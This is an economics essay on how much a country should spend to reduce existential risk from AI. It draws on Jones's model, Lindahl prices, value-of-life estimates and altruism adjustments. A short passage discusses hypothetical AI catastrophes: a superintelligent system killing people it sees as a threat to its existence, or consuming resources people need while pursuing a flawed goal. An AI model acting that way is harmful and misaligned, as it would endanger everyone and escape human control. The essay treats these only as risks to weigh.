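A government could avoid some of these conflicts by charging each person in proportion to what the protection is worth to them. Economists call these charges Lindahl prices, after the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl. If the programme cost $950 billion, the 25-year-olds could pay $8,906 each, the 50-year-olds $11,875 and the 75-year-olds $5,938. Everyone would then pay about 99% of what the protection is worth to them, so all 100 million would gain, whereas a flat charge of $9,500 would leave 60 million worse off.

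The programme actually costs $1.05 trillion, but people would pay at most $960 billion for it between them. Any way of raising the money, including matched charges, must therefore leave someone worse off. In general, a measure can be funded by charges that leave everyone better off only if it passes the summed test.

The government would also have to know each person's value, and people have reason to misstate it. Suppose a 50-year-old values the $950 billion programme at $12,000 but claims to value it at $2,000. Her charge falls by almost $9,900, and her protection stays the same. It would take a million people like her to wipe out the programme's $10 billion margin, so her own lie is very unlikely to stop it, but everyone else has the same incentive to lie.

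A flat charge creates different incentives to lie. At a charge of $9,500, a 50-year-old would gain $2,500 if the programme went ahead, so she might claim it is worth a million dollars to her. A 25-year-old would lose $500 and might say it is worth nothing. Wage studies have an advantage here, because workers who accept a dangerous job are not trying to influence a policy on AI.

Charging by age group would remove most of the reward for lying, because officials can check a person's age and estimate the group's average value from wages or surveys. It would still overcharge people who value safety less than others of their age. Other schemes make it in each person's interest to answer honestly by charging them for the effect of their answer on everyone else. In a large country one answer almost never has an effect, so people would have little reason to lie or to think carefully about their answer.

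### How much a typical person would spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, avoids these conflicts by assuming that everyone is the same. Adding up individual values, taking a vote and requiring unanimous consent then all give the same answer, so he can ask how much one typical American would spend. In his earlier paper he asked what risk is worth taking for faster growth, whereas here he assumes that AI will arrive and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

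The person has income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and safety spending *x*. Extinction may strike once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with probability δ(*x*), which falls as spending rises. If the person survives, the rest of life is worth *V*, multiplied by a discount factor β because it lies in the future. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + [1 − δ(*x*)] × β*V*.

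At the best level of spending, the last dollar must do as much good in one use as in the other, which gives the first-order condition

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

The left side is the welfare lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving.

If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the condition can also take the form

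*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01. He assumes a 1% risk and values a life at 180 times yearly consumption ($10 million divided by about $56,000). Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%, his rough estimate of the share of GDP worth spending.

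His full model replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve. In the baseline, half of the 1% risk remains however much is spent, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. With gamma at 2, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This is far above 1.8% mainly because the curve makes safety work much more effective than he had guessed. At that level, 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.275% instead of 0.01%.

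Changing one assumption at a time puts optimal spending between 5.9% of GDP, when money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, when the person also values one future generation. Without that concern for the future, the highest figure is 23.2%, when the risk starts at 2%. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values for the risk (zero to 2%), the share of it that money could remove (none to all), and the value of a life ($5 million to $15 million). Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was low and safety work was ineffective.

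These figures come from the March 2025 draft, and the 1.8% and 15.8% also appear in Jones's January draft. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most cases, without counting future generations. Jones has gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as the economist Justin Wolfers discloses in Platypus Economics, but he wrote the paper before the move.

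### Ten years of spending at one year's price

The 15.8% fails an ordinary cost-benefit check. Spending that share of $56,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. This lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 to each person at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be that the model compares the protection from ten years of spending with the consumption lost in a single year. When the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending is zero. It would also be zero in most of the random runs.

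The rough estimate has the same problem. Multiplying 0.01 by a 1% risk and $10 million gives $1,000 a person, or 1.8% of one year's consumption. But that amount has to fund the whole effort, so spread over ten years it is about 0.18% a year.

With the cost corrected, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4%. At a 5% risk the best level is 8.3% of GDP a year, and at 10% it is the original 15.8%. These figures are calculations from Jones's formula, not published results. On these figures, his case for very large spending holds only if the risk is about ten times as high as he assumed, or if safety work is much more effective. Some experts put the risk that high. AI Impacts' latest median was 10%, although that figure has no ten-year deadline and includes outcomes in which people survive.

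### Preferred spending at 25, 50 and 75

The typical American in the model is about 40 and has 40 years left. People with more or fewer years to lose would choose differently. The table applies Jones's formula to the ages in the example country and keeps his other assumptions. The table counts only the years a person has left after the ten years, because extinction comes at the end of them. The third column values each of those years at $250,000. The last column instead uses the example country's VSLs, spread evenly over each person's remaining years.

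| Age now | Years left after the ten-year wait | Preferred share at $250,000 a year | Preferred share with VSLs of $9 million, $12 million and $6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 45 | 20% | 16% |
| 50 | 20 | 11% | 17% |
| 75 | 2 | 0% | 0% |

These figures are also calculated from his formula. They apply at his 1% risk if the cost covers one year, as in his paper, and at a 10% risk if it covers all ten years.

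If every year of life has the same value, the 25-year-old wants almost twice as much spending as the 50-year-old. Measured VSLs fall less with age than this assumption implies, and with the example country's values the two want the same amount. The 75-year-old's preference for spending nothing depends less on these values, because ten of their 12 remaining years will have passed before the danger arrives. At $250,000 per year of life, anyone with less than about 17 years left would prefer to spend nothing. If the catastrophe could come at any time during the decade, older people would have more to lose, and more of them would want some protection.

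The example country can't give each age group its own level of safety. With the figures in the third column and equal charges, the Samuelson condition selects about 14% of GDP, because it averages everyone's values. A series of majority votes between different levels would settle on 11%. The 25-year-olds couldn't raise it, because the other 60 million people would oppose an increase, and the 75-year-olds are too few to lower it.

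### Two other estimates

Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures to reduce the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, which they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion in total over ten years. They estimate that together these measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives saved. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume all the benefit comes after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans already alive, and the rest go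 to children born during the decade. The benefit to existing Americans is therefore $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

Most of these choices are cautious. With a VSL of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are 20 times the cost. But the cautious estimate assumes that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 points, and they support this assumption with a thought experiment. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. For existing Americans the measures break even at about 0.08 points, so the cautious estimate leaves little room for error.

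The case for the pandemic measures is stronger than the overall figure suggests. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost. History is at least a rough guide to how often such pandemics occur, but there is no similar guide for AI.

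AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemized costs. By the same method, the benefits to existing Americans alone would cover that $10 billion if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000. This is much easier to justify than spending 15.8% of GDP, but it doesn't show that another $100 billion would be worth spending.

Growiec and Prettner ask what a benevolent planner would choose for humanity, though they acknowledge that it is unclear how to combine different people's attitudes to risk. They conclude that the planner would pay large amounts to lower the risk of extinction, even if its preferences make the gamble on AI attractive. They also calculate the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The table gives their results, assuming that future welfare counts for 3%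 less each year and that AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The last column is calculated from their results and welfare formula.

| Gamma | Highest risk accepted | Implied value of a year of life, as a multiple of yearly consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 |

Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their own table of results shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.

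The very low limits come mostly from the high value the formula puts on being alive. In his earlier paper, Jones valued a year of life at about six times yearly consumption and found a risk of 4.9% acceptable with gamma at 2. Growiec and Prettner use a scale on which present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death. With gamma at 2, this gives a year of life a money value far higher than anything people are known to pay for their own safety, so amounts calculated with this formula don't belong in a sum of individual values. The direction of the result is more useful and matches Jones's finding that the higher gamma is, the less risk is worth taking for growth.

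### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Shulman and Thornley assume that the measures they list remove more than ten times as much risk per dollar as the first dollars in Jones's baseline, and neither figure comes from data. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asks what risk reduction per dollar Jones assumed, and worries that a sudden, large increase in funding could do net harm. Jones's formula rules this out because it assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. But safety research can help companies build more powerful systems, and people in the field often accuse one another of making things worse.

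Safety spending may also be impossible to separate from the pace of AI. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. They would then slow growth and delay medical treatments, effects that Jones's model leaves out. In the example country, the safety programme would therefore be more like slower deployment, and old people would lose the most.

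Jones supports his large numbers by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as high. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Lashkari adds that Covid deaths were visible and the cost of preventing them was fairly clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative. People who stayed at home in 2020 were also partly protecting themselves, so the lost output is weak evidence of what they would pay for a public good that would protect them whether or not they paid.

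Other comparisons give much lower figures. Lashkari reports that the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change. According to the economist Joshua Gans, fellow economist Judith Chevalier inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from what society spends on preventing asteroid impacts. At that value the safety programme would be worth $75 billion, less than a tenth of its cost. But protection from asteroids is also a public good, so countries can free-ride on each other's spending and probably spend less on it than it is worth to their citizens. A value of life inferred from that spending is therefore probably too low.

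Even a measure that passes the summed test may not be the best use of the money. The safety programme costs $10.5 million for each expected life saved, nearly nine times as much as airbags. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's (2025) post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, makes a more extreme comparison with charities in poor countries, some of which save a life for about $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones was using the government's standard test, which values American lives at what Americans would pay. That explains the difference, but a citizen who cares equally about everyone would still rather spend the $10.5 million on saving 2,100 people abroad than one at home, as long as the charities could use that much more money equally well.

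Gans doubts a common argument that a superintelligent system would kill people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. He replies that people have no reason to threaten a system so valuable to them, and he takes the fact that nobody is slowing down as evidence of AI's value. But AI companies get much of the profit and bear little of the potential loss, so their decision to continue doesn't show that AI is worth the risk to everyone else.

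His reply also covers only one way a catastrophe could happen. In several of the cases that Growiec and Prettner describe, the system causes a catastrophe without hostility towards people or fear of them, by using energy or materials they need to live or by pursuing a goal that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water. Gans himself thinks malicious people could do serious harm with AI well before a superintelligent system exists, and safety spending could reduce that risk too.

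## Deciding whether to count people's concern for others

When values vary by age, the safety programme is worth $960 billion and costs $1,050 billion. The $960 billion includes only what each person would pay for their own safety. It seems too low, because most people would also give something up to protect their families, and many would do so for strangers.

If concern for others adds 30% to the value of everyone's safety, the benefits rise to 1.3 × $960 billion = $1,248 billion, and the programme passes with a net gain of $198 billion. But people who care about one another may also mind what the others have to pay. If the 30% applies to costs as well as benefits, the programme still fails, and its net loss grows from $90 billion to $117 billion.

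### What one person may want for another

Two people, Alice (1) and Bob (2), each have a chance of survival *s*, an amount of money *m*, and a private welfare *v* that depends on *s* and *m*. The strength of Alice's concern for Bob is *k*, and *U*₁ is her welfare including that concern.

| Alice's attitude to Bob | Her overall welfare |
|---|---|
| Selfish | *U*₁ = *v*₁(*s*₁, *m*₁) |
| Pure altruism | *U*₁ = *v*₁(*s*₁, *m*₁) + *k* × *v*₂(*s*₂, *m*₂) |
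| Safety-focused altruism | *U*₁ = *v*₁(*s*₁, *m*₁) + *k* × *s*₂ |
| Wealth-focused altruism | *U*₁ = *v*₁(*s*₁, *m*₁) + *k* × *m*₂ |
| Judging Bob's trade-offs by her own | *U*₁ = *v*₁(*s*₁, *m*₁) + *k* × *v*₁(*s*₂, *m*₂) |

If Alice is a pure altruist and Bob would rather keep $10,500 than have the programme's protection, she also prefers that he keep the money. If her concern is safety-focused, she wants him protected whatever he has to pay. If it is wealth-focused, she cares only about how much money he has left. In the last row, she cares about both his safety and his money, but she weighs them at the rate she would use for herself, even if he disagrees.

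### Why pure altruism cancels out

The economist Theodore Bergstrom's *When is a Man's Life Worth More Than His Human Capital?* (1982) shows that if people are pure altruists, the selfish VSL is the right one to use. Michael Jones-Lee later extended this result.

Bergstrom's *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (a 2004 working paper, published in 2006) illustrates this with a choice of apartment. Alice and Bob could pay $250 a month more for a larger apartment with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The total is $300, so the move looks worthwhile. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Both are $25 worse off, and because each also minds half of the other's loss, both feel $37.50 worse off. The $300 includes what each would pay for the other to have a room, but leaves out how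 much each minds the other paying rent for it.

The same thing happens with safety. Suppose Alice and Bob are both pure altruists with the same *k*, and a planner wants to make *U*₁ + *U*₂ as large as possible. Adding their two welfare functions gives

*U*₁ + *U*₂ = (1 + *k*) × *v*₁ + (1 + *k*) × *v*₂.

The planner first divides the money between Alice and Bob so that an extra dollar adds the same private welfare, λ, for each. If it added more for Bob, moving a dollar from Alice to him would raise the total. Once their concern for each other is included, an extra dollar for either person is worth (1 + *k*) × λ.

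The planner then considers a little more protection for both. If their selfish VSLs are *V*₁ and *V*₂, each unit of protection is worth λ × *V*₁ to Alice and λ × *V*₂ to Bob. With their concern for each other, it adds (1 + *k*) × λ × (*V*₁ + *V*₂). If it costs *C*′ dollars, paying for it takes away (1 + *k*) × λ × *C*′. The planner should stop buying when the gain equals the loss:

(1 + *k*) × λ × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) = (1 + *k*) × λ × *C*′.

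Both sides contain (1 + *k*) × λ, so it cancels and leaves *V*₁ + *V*₂ = *C*′. This is the Samuelson condition with selfish values. Alice's love for Bob makes his safety and his money matter more to her by the same factor.

The result requires that extra money and extra safety each add less welfare as a person gets more of them, and that protection not become cheaper per unit as the country buys more. It also requires that no cash gift remain that both giver and receiver would welcome. Suppose a grandmother would gladly give up $1,200 for her grandson to have $1,000. A useless programme that took $1,200 from her, gave him $1,000 and wasted the rest would please them both. But she could do better by giving him the money herself, so her approval is not evidence that the programme is any good.

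Family members can make such gifts on their own. The condition is less plausible for strangers, because a rich citizen might want all the rich to support the poor without wanting to do it alone. Everyone could then favour a safety programme that mostly helped the poor, even if it failed a test that counted only people's concern for themselves. But pure altruists would do better to give cash, because the poor could spend it as they liked.

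Bergstrom also shows that if selfish values add up to more than a project's cost, even a large project's, the government can divide the bill so that everyone gains privately. Pure altruists will then be pleased for each other as well. This holds even if some welcome gifts remain unmade. But everyone might still favor a large project that costs more than the total of their selfish values, because one person may accept a private loss for the sake of another's gain. Under the conditions above, selfish values still give the right direction for changing the level of a public good. If they add up to less than the cost of a little more protection, no increase can leave everyone better off.

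### When concern should raise or lower the VSL

The cancellation fails if Alice and Bob care about each other's safety but not about each other's money. Protection then adds λ × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) + 2*k*, while a dollar of cost takes away only λ. The condition becomes

*V*₁ + *V*₂ + 2*k*/λ = *C*′.

Here *k*/λ is what each person would pay per unit of the other's safety, and all of it counts toward the value of safety. Jones-Lee (1991), in *Altruism and the value of other people's safety*, proved that adding the full amount is correct only if people's altruism is limited to each other's safety. If they also care a little about each other's other interests, the right figure is between the selfish value and the value with all of *k*/λ added.

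When people's concern for others is focused on wealth, protection adds only λ × (*V*₁ + *V*₂), while each dollar of cost takes away λ + *k*, so the selfish VSL is too high.

Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*, extended the analysis to mixtures of these motives. When everyone is alike, his rule comes down to

correct VSL = selfish VSL × (1 + *S*)/(1 + *N*),

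where *S* is the total weight a person gives to other people's safety, relative to their own, and *N* is the total weight they give to other people's money. The two weights are equal for a pure altruist, so the selfish VSL stands. With *S* at 0.3 and *N* at zero, it rises by 30%, and the safety programme passes. With *S* still at 0.3, the programme passes as long as *N* is below about 0.19. People therefore don't have to be indifferent to their neighbours' tax bills for the verdict to change. They only have to care noticeably more about their neighbours' safety.

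According to Brady (2008) in *The Value of Human Life*, Jones-Lee suggested that adjusting the VSL for altruism would raise it by 10 to 40%. The programme would then be worth between $1,056 billion and $1,344 billion, so it would pass throughout this range, though by only $6 billion at the low end.

Alice might also value Bob's protection at what she would pay for her own, and he might do the same for her. Suppose she is 25 and would pay $9,000 for the programme's protection, while he is 75 and would pay $6,000. If each gives the other's welfare half the weight of their own, and a dollar adds as much welfare for one as for the other, the planner should value her protection at ($9,000 + 0.5 × $6,000)/1.5 = $8,000 and his at ($6,000 + 0.5 × $9,000)/1.5 = $7,000. The total is still $15,000. Jones-Lee showed that Bergstrom's result holds in this case, but the unchanged total here depends on each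 caring equally about the other. If only Alice cared about Bob, the total would be $16,000.

### What surveys and experiments can separate

The simplest way to find out which kind of concern people have is to compare what they would pay for a private device with what they would pay for a public programme that makes everyone equally safer. For instance, a 50-year-old in the example country might be willing to pay $12,000 for her own protection and give other people a total weight of 30%. The programme is worth $9,600 to the average citizen, and the government plans to charge everyone else $10,500 each.

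| Her concern for others | Most she would pay for the public programme |
|---|---|
| None | $12,000 |
| Safety-focused | $12,000 + 0.3 × $9,600 = $14,880 |
| Pure | $12,000 − 0.3 × $900 = $11,730 |
| Wealth-focused | $12,000 − 0.3 × $10,500 = $8,850 |

If she answers above $12,000, she may have safety-focused concern, or she may be a pure altruist who thinks the programme is worth more to the others than it costs them. An answer below $12,000 is evidence against safety-focused concern, but it doesn't show which of the other two she has.

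In 1996, the economist Magnus Johannesson and two colleagues offered one group of people a safety device for their cars and another group a public programme of road improvements that would cut the risk by the same amount. People were willing to pay more for the device. The researchers called this surprising, though they showed that some kinds of altruist could answer that way without being inconsistent.

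Andersson and Lindberg (2009), in *Benevolence and the value of road safety*, tried to find out whose safety people would pay for. In 1998 they posted questionnaires to 1,950 people in the Swedish city of Örebro, and 55% replied. Each questionnaire described a measure that would eliminate the user's risk of death or severe injury in city traffic. Four groups considered a device for themselves, one of their children, their household, or a relative or friend, respectively. A fifth group considered a public programme that everyone in the city would have to fund.

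| Who becomes safer | Willingness to pay, compared with a device for oneself |
|---|---|
| One child at home | 2 to 3 times as much |
| The whole household | 70 to 85% more |
| A relative or friend outside the household | 33 to 51% as much |
| Everyone in the city | 33 to 57% as much |

Some of these answers are inconsistent. Respondents valued a device for one child more than devices for the whole household, which usually includes the child. Nearly everyone who answered about a child was a mother, so part of the gap may come from comparing different people. Respondents would also pay a third to a half as much for one friend as for themselves, yet they would pay less for the whole city, themselves included, than for themselves alone.

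Pure altruism can't easily explain such a large drop. In the example country it lowers the 50-year-old's answer by only 2%, even though the programme costs more than it is worth. Andersson and Lindberg suggest other explanations. People may expect public programmes to be inefficient, or they may enjoy giving a present but not paying a tax. They may also be unwilling to contribute if they expect others to avoid paying. All of these would also affect answers about a national AI safety programme, and none of them shows how much people care about each other.

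Andersson and Lindberg added a more direct test. They asked people who would buy the device for a relative or friend whether they would instead buy a voucher for the same amount, which the recipient could spend on the device or anything else. A pure altruist should like the voucher at least as much. Only 14 to 18% of these people accepted it, or about 3 to 4% of everyone who got the question. Andersson and Lindberg also describe an experiment by Jacobsson and colleagues, in which 41% of subjects were willing to give nicotine patches to a diabetes patient who smoked. Of those donors, 81% would have given less if the gift were money.

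These refusals are the best evidence that people's concern for others is mainly for their safety and health. They aren't conclusive, because a voucher can seem an odd present, and Andersson and Lindberg say they can't rule out pure altruism among those who refused. Both tests also involve one identifiable recipient, whereas a national programme would protect millions of strangers and make them pay for it.

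In *Estimating an Altruism Adjusted Measure of the Value of a Statistical Life*, Long (2013) measured concern for other people's safety separately from concern for their money. In an online survey, he asked about 500 Americans to split ten medical products or safety inventions with one other person, such as a relative, a co-worker or a stranger. Each product would cut the recipient's ten-year risk of death by 1 in 1,000, the same as the safety programme. Respondents also split ten scratch-off tickets, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $25,000. On average, they gave away 4.34 of the products and 2.77 of the tickets.

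Long converted the answers into weights and applied them to a simulated population of families, friends and strangers. The average weight on other people's safety was 2.2 times the average weight on their money. This ratio is a rough estimate of the multiplier because *S* and *N* are so large in a large population that the 1s in Jones-Lee's formula hardly matter. With a multiplier of 2.2, the safety programme would be worth about $2.1 trillion, twice its cost.

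However, Long's direct estimates of the multiplier were unstable. Across 25 simulated populations, the median was 7.3, the nine most central results ranged from 1.1 to 13.0, and six were negative, which Long calls nonsensical. His conference abstract gives 1.57. He trusts the simple ratio more than the direct estimates and concludes that the true multiplier is probably around 2.

The questions themselves are a bigger problem than the instability. Someone who gave each stranger even a tenth of the weight they gave themselves would value the safety of a country of 100 million at 10 million times their own, and nobody behaves like that. How people share ten free gifts with one other person probably reflects their sense of fairness, which may be stronger for medicine than for lottery tickets. The stakes also differed, since at a VSL of $10 million each product is worth $10,000, while each ticket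 is worth $25 on average. People may also object more to a tax on their neighbours than they would enjoy giving them a ticket. Long's survey is therefore better evidence that the multiplier is above 1 than that it is about 2, though the safety programme needs a multiplier of only 1.09.

Other surveys suggest that people don't value strangers at a fixed rate per head. In research that Bergstrom describes, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. To reduce it for everyone in the United States, they would pay about six times as much as for themselves alone, although the country has more than 30 times as many people as the state. An analyst who multiplied a value per stranger by the population would get absurd totals from either answer.

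In *The Limits of Self-Interest*, Finkel argues that valuation shouldn't start with questions about small personal risks. A regulation may cost billions of dollars and save thousands of lives, and people may support it out of a sense of "shared purpose" that they don't consider when asked about a bicycle helmet. He therefore surveyed 744 Americans in 2012 about their contributions to national programmes that would prevent a given number of deaths. The answers can include concern for others, but Finkel accepts that his method can't distinguish safety-focused concern from pure concern, so some of the value may be double counted.

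He points out that American welfare programmes provide less than 10% of their value in cash, and takes this as a sign that the country leans towards paternalism. This is weak support for a higher VSL, because voters may prefer food and medical aid to cash for other reasons, such as distrust of the recipients. A later survey experiment by Branden Johnson, in *Estimating the Net Benefits of Environmental, Public Health and Safety Regulations*, is national in scale and includes a test meant to separate concern for other people's longevity from concern for their overall welfare.

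Laboratory experiments can control who pays and who benefits. *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies* (Beeson, 2020) compared people's bids for group insurance in two settings. In the consumer setting, people knew their own position in the group. In the citizen setting, they bid before learning their position, which made them consider everyone's costs and benefits. Pure altruism best fitted the bids in the consumer setting, while those in the citizen setting could have come from either pure altruism or self-interest.

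A second experiment changed how the group shared the tax, which affected what people would pay when they knew their positions but not when they didn't. Both findings support Bergstrom's warning that an altruist's answer depends on what the others have to pay. However, the first experiment tested self-interest, pure altruism and several kinds of concern for equality or for the worst off, but not safety-focused altruism. Insurance gives people little chance to show such altruism anyway, since the case for it rests on people treating death differently from other losses.

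A survey on AI risk could separate the motives better than most of these studies by telling respondents what everyone else would pay. Bergstrom credits the economist Per-Olov Johansson with the idea of telling respondents that every other person will pay exactly what the measure is worth to that person. Finkel reports that the EPA has recommended the same design. In the example country, a 50-year-old would learn that the 25-year-olds will each pay $9,000 and the 75-year-olds $6,000. A pure altruist then has no reason to offer more than her own $12,000, because nobody else gains or loses overall. If she offers $14,000, the extra $2,000 reflects safety-focused concern, provided she believes the figures and isn't just expressing support for the cause.

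### Grandparents, parents and children

Slower deployment raises a different problem, because its main harms in the example are deaths rather than taxes. Pure and safety-focused altruists would both count those deaths, so the distinction between them matters less than whether people care as much about their older relatives as about their younger ones.

Bostrom points out that grandparents care about the young, but people also love their parents and grandparents and may want cures to arrive in time for them. He suggests that concern for kin may come to "roughly a wash". He doesn't think friendship clearly favors the old or the young either, because the very old have lost many of their friends and the very young haven't made many yet.

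We can test this with the example country. Suppose it consists of 20 million families, each with one 75-year-old, two 50-year-olds and two 25-year-olds. Everyone gives relatives of their own generation 20% of the weight they give themselves. The weights they give to older and younger relatives vary across the table.

| Weight on younger and older relatives | Slower deployment at $10 million a life | Slower deployment at VSLs of $9 million, $12 million and $6 million |
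|---|---|---|
| No concern for any relatives | −$200 billion | +$120 billion |
| 20% for both | −$360 billion | +$216 billion |
| 30% for younger, 10% for older | +$60 billion | +$492 billion |
| 10% for younger, 30% for older | −$780 billion | −$60 billion |

When concern is equal in all directions, it magnifies the result without changing its sign, which is close to what Bostrom suggests. But a moderate preference for younger relatives is enough to make slower deployment pass under both sets of values, and an equally strong preference for older relatives makes it fail under both. These totals apply only if the concern is for relatives' safety. For pure altruists who meet Bergstrom's conditions, the figures in the first row still apply.

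Concern for relatives doesn't always change individual views in the expected direction, either. With the VSLs that vary by age, the grandmother in each family loses $24,000 from slower deployment, while her four younger relatives gain $30,000 between them. She would support it only if she valued each relative's gain at more than 80% of an equal gain to herself. Her 50-year-old son might need less concern for his relatives to change his view. Slower deployment raises his and his wife's chances of survival by 0.5 per 1,000 each and his children's by 1 each, but lowers his mother's by 4. If he counts only chances of survival, whatever the person's age, he will oppose the delay once he gives each relative more than a third of the weight he gives himself.

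The evidence on whose safety people care about most is mixed. The Örebro mothers valued a child's safety at two to three times their own, while people valued the safety of relatives and friends outside the household at half their own or less. But the first figure is for children under 18, and the example country has only adults. Long found that people gave the most safety products to children under five and people in their sixties, and significantly fewer to young adults and people aged 80 and over. That doesn't suggest a strong preference for a 25-year-old over a 75-year-old.

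Bostrom's suggestion is therefore reasonable for adults, though nobody has shown that it is right. In a real country, following it would probably understate the case for caution, because millions of parents have healthy children who have time to wait. Parents of a child with a fatal illness would favor less caution. Concern for descendants who don't exist yet would strengthen the case for caution, but how much weight they should have is a separate question.

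Grief is another reason the two sides may not cancel. People would pay to protect a parent partly for their own sake, to avoid the grief of losing her. A death from delayed treatment leaves a family to mourn, but extinction would leave no one. Surveys about road accidents may therefore overstate this part of the value when applied to extinction.

### Protecting people who would rather keep the money

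Brady argues for counting safety-focused concern. Government agencies value public safety with figures for private risk, and he says this makes sense only if people don't care about each other's safety or if that concern should be ignored. He thinks the evidence refutes the first assumption. The second rests on Bergstrom's argument, which applies to pure altruists. If Peter would pay more for Paul's safety than for other improvements in Paul's life, agencies that leave this out will reject measures that people would willingly fund. The economist Michael Hanemann, whom Bergstrom cites, says that a value based on altruism is as legitimate as one held for any other reason.

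The objection to counting people's concern for others' safety is that it overrides what the recipients want. A 75-year-old who values the programme's protection at $6,000 but pays a flat charge of $10,500 is $4,500 worse off. Her neighbours' concern for her safety helps the programme pass even though she would be better off without it.

This is a serious objection to the flat charge, but the government could ask the people who feel the concern to pay for it. Suppose it charges each 75-year-old $5,900 and everyone else $11,650, which raises the full $1,050 billion. If everyone's concern is safety-focused and adds 30%, each person would pay up to $2,880 for other people's protection, on top of what they would pay for their own. The 25-year-olds would then pay up to $11,880 and the 50-year-olds up to $14,880, so both groups would prefer the programme to keeping their money. The 75-year-olds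 also gain, even if they count only their own safety and their own bill. Counting safety-focused concern therefore doesn't have to harm anyone by their own standards.

That reply doesn't work when the disagreement is about which risks to take. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch with a 50% risk of extinction can still raise a 75-year-old's life expectancy. Her son might want to protect her from that gamble when she would rather take it. Counting his concern only about the danger from AI, and not about her chance of dying while she waits, would override her judgement about her own life. An analyst who counts such concern should at least include both risks.

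How much safety-focused concern should count also depends on what people do to protect themselves. Dickie (2018), in *Self-protection, altruism and the value of statistical life*, shows that it should count in full when public protection works only alongside people's own precautions, and not at all when the two are perfect substitutes. If drivers fully offset a safer road by taking less care, paying for the road doesn't make them safer. Most cases fall between these extremes. People have few precautions to relax against an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, which favours counting more of the concern. An engineered plague would be different, because people could reduce their risk by staying at home.

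Some apparent concern for others may really be disagreement about the odds. A woman who thinks the programme would cut the risk by 10 in 1,000 may want it for a neighbour who won't pay because he thinks it would do nothing. If an analyst adds her payment for his safety to the total, her forecast counts for both her protection and his, and his own forecast has less influence. This doesn't matter much for road accidents, where people disagree little about the odds, but they disagree far more about AI. The analyst should therefore choose a probability first, ask everyone to assume it, and count only the concern that remains.

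## Deciding whether one shared catastrophe is worse than many separate deaths

People who care about one another's safety may still consider only each person's chance of dying, not whether the deaths would happen separately or all at once.

Suppose the example country could remove one of two dangers. One is a disease that gives each citizen an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The toll would almost certainly be within 1,000 of the expected 100,000, so the country can treat 100,000 deaths as certain. The other is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Apart from a possible small difference over inheritances, selfish citizens would pay the same to remove either danger, a total of $960 billion using VSLs that vary by age.

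Someone who would rather face the disease is catastrophe-averse. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of possible death tolls when the expected toll is the same, and calls the opposite preference catastrophe acceptance.

### How much depends on the answer

A simple way to measure the attitude is to let the harm of *d* deaths be *d* raised to a power *a*. An exponent of 1 is neutral, and anything higher is catastrophe-averse. The AI catastrophe is then worse than the disease by a factor of

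0.001 × (100,000,000)^*a* / (100,000)^*a* = 1,000^(*a* − 1).

The table multiplies the benefit of lower AI risk by this factor. It does not multiply the harm from delayed medicine, because those deaths would come one at a time.

| Exponent | Shared risk, relative to separate deaths | Safety programme, after its cost | Slower deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.33 | −$732 billion | −$522 billion |
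| 1 | 1 | −$90 billion | +$120 billion |
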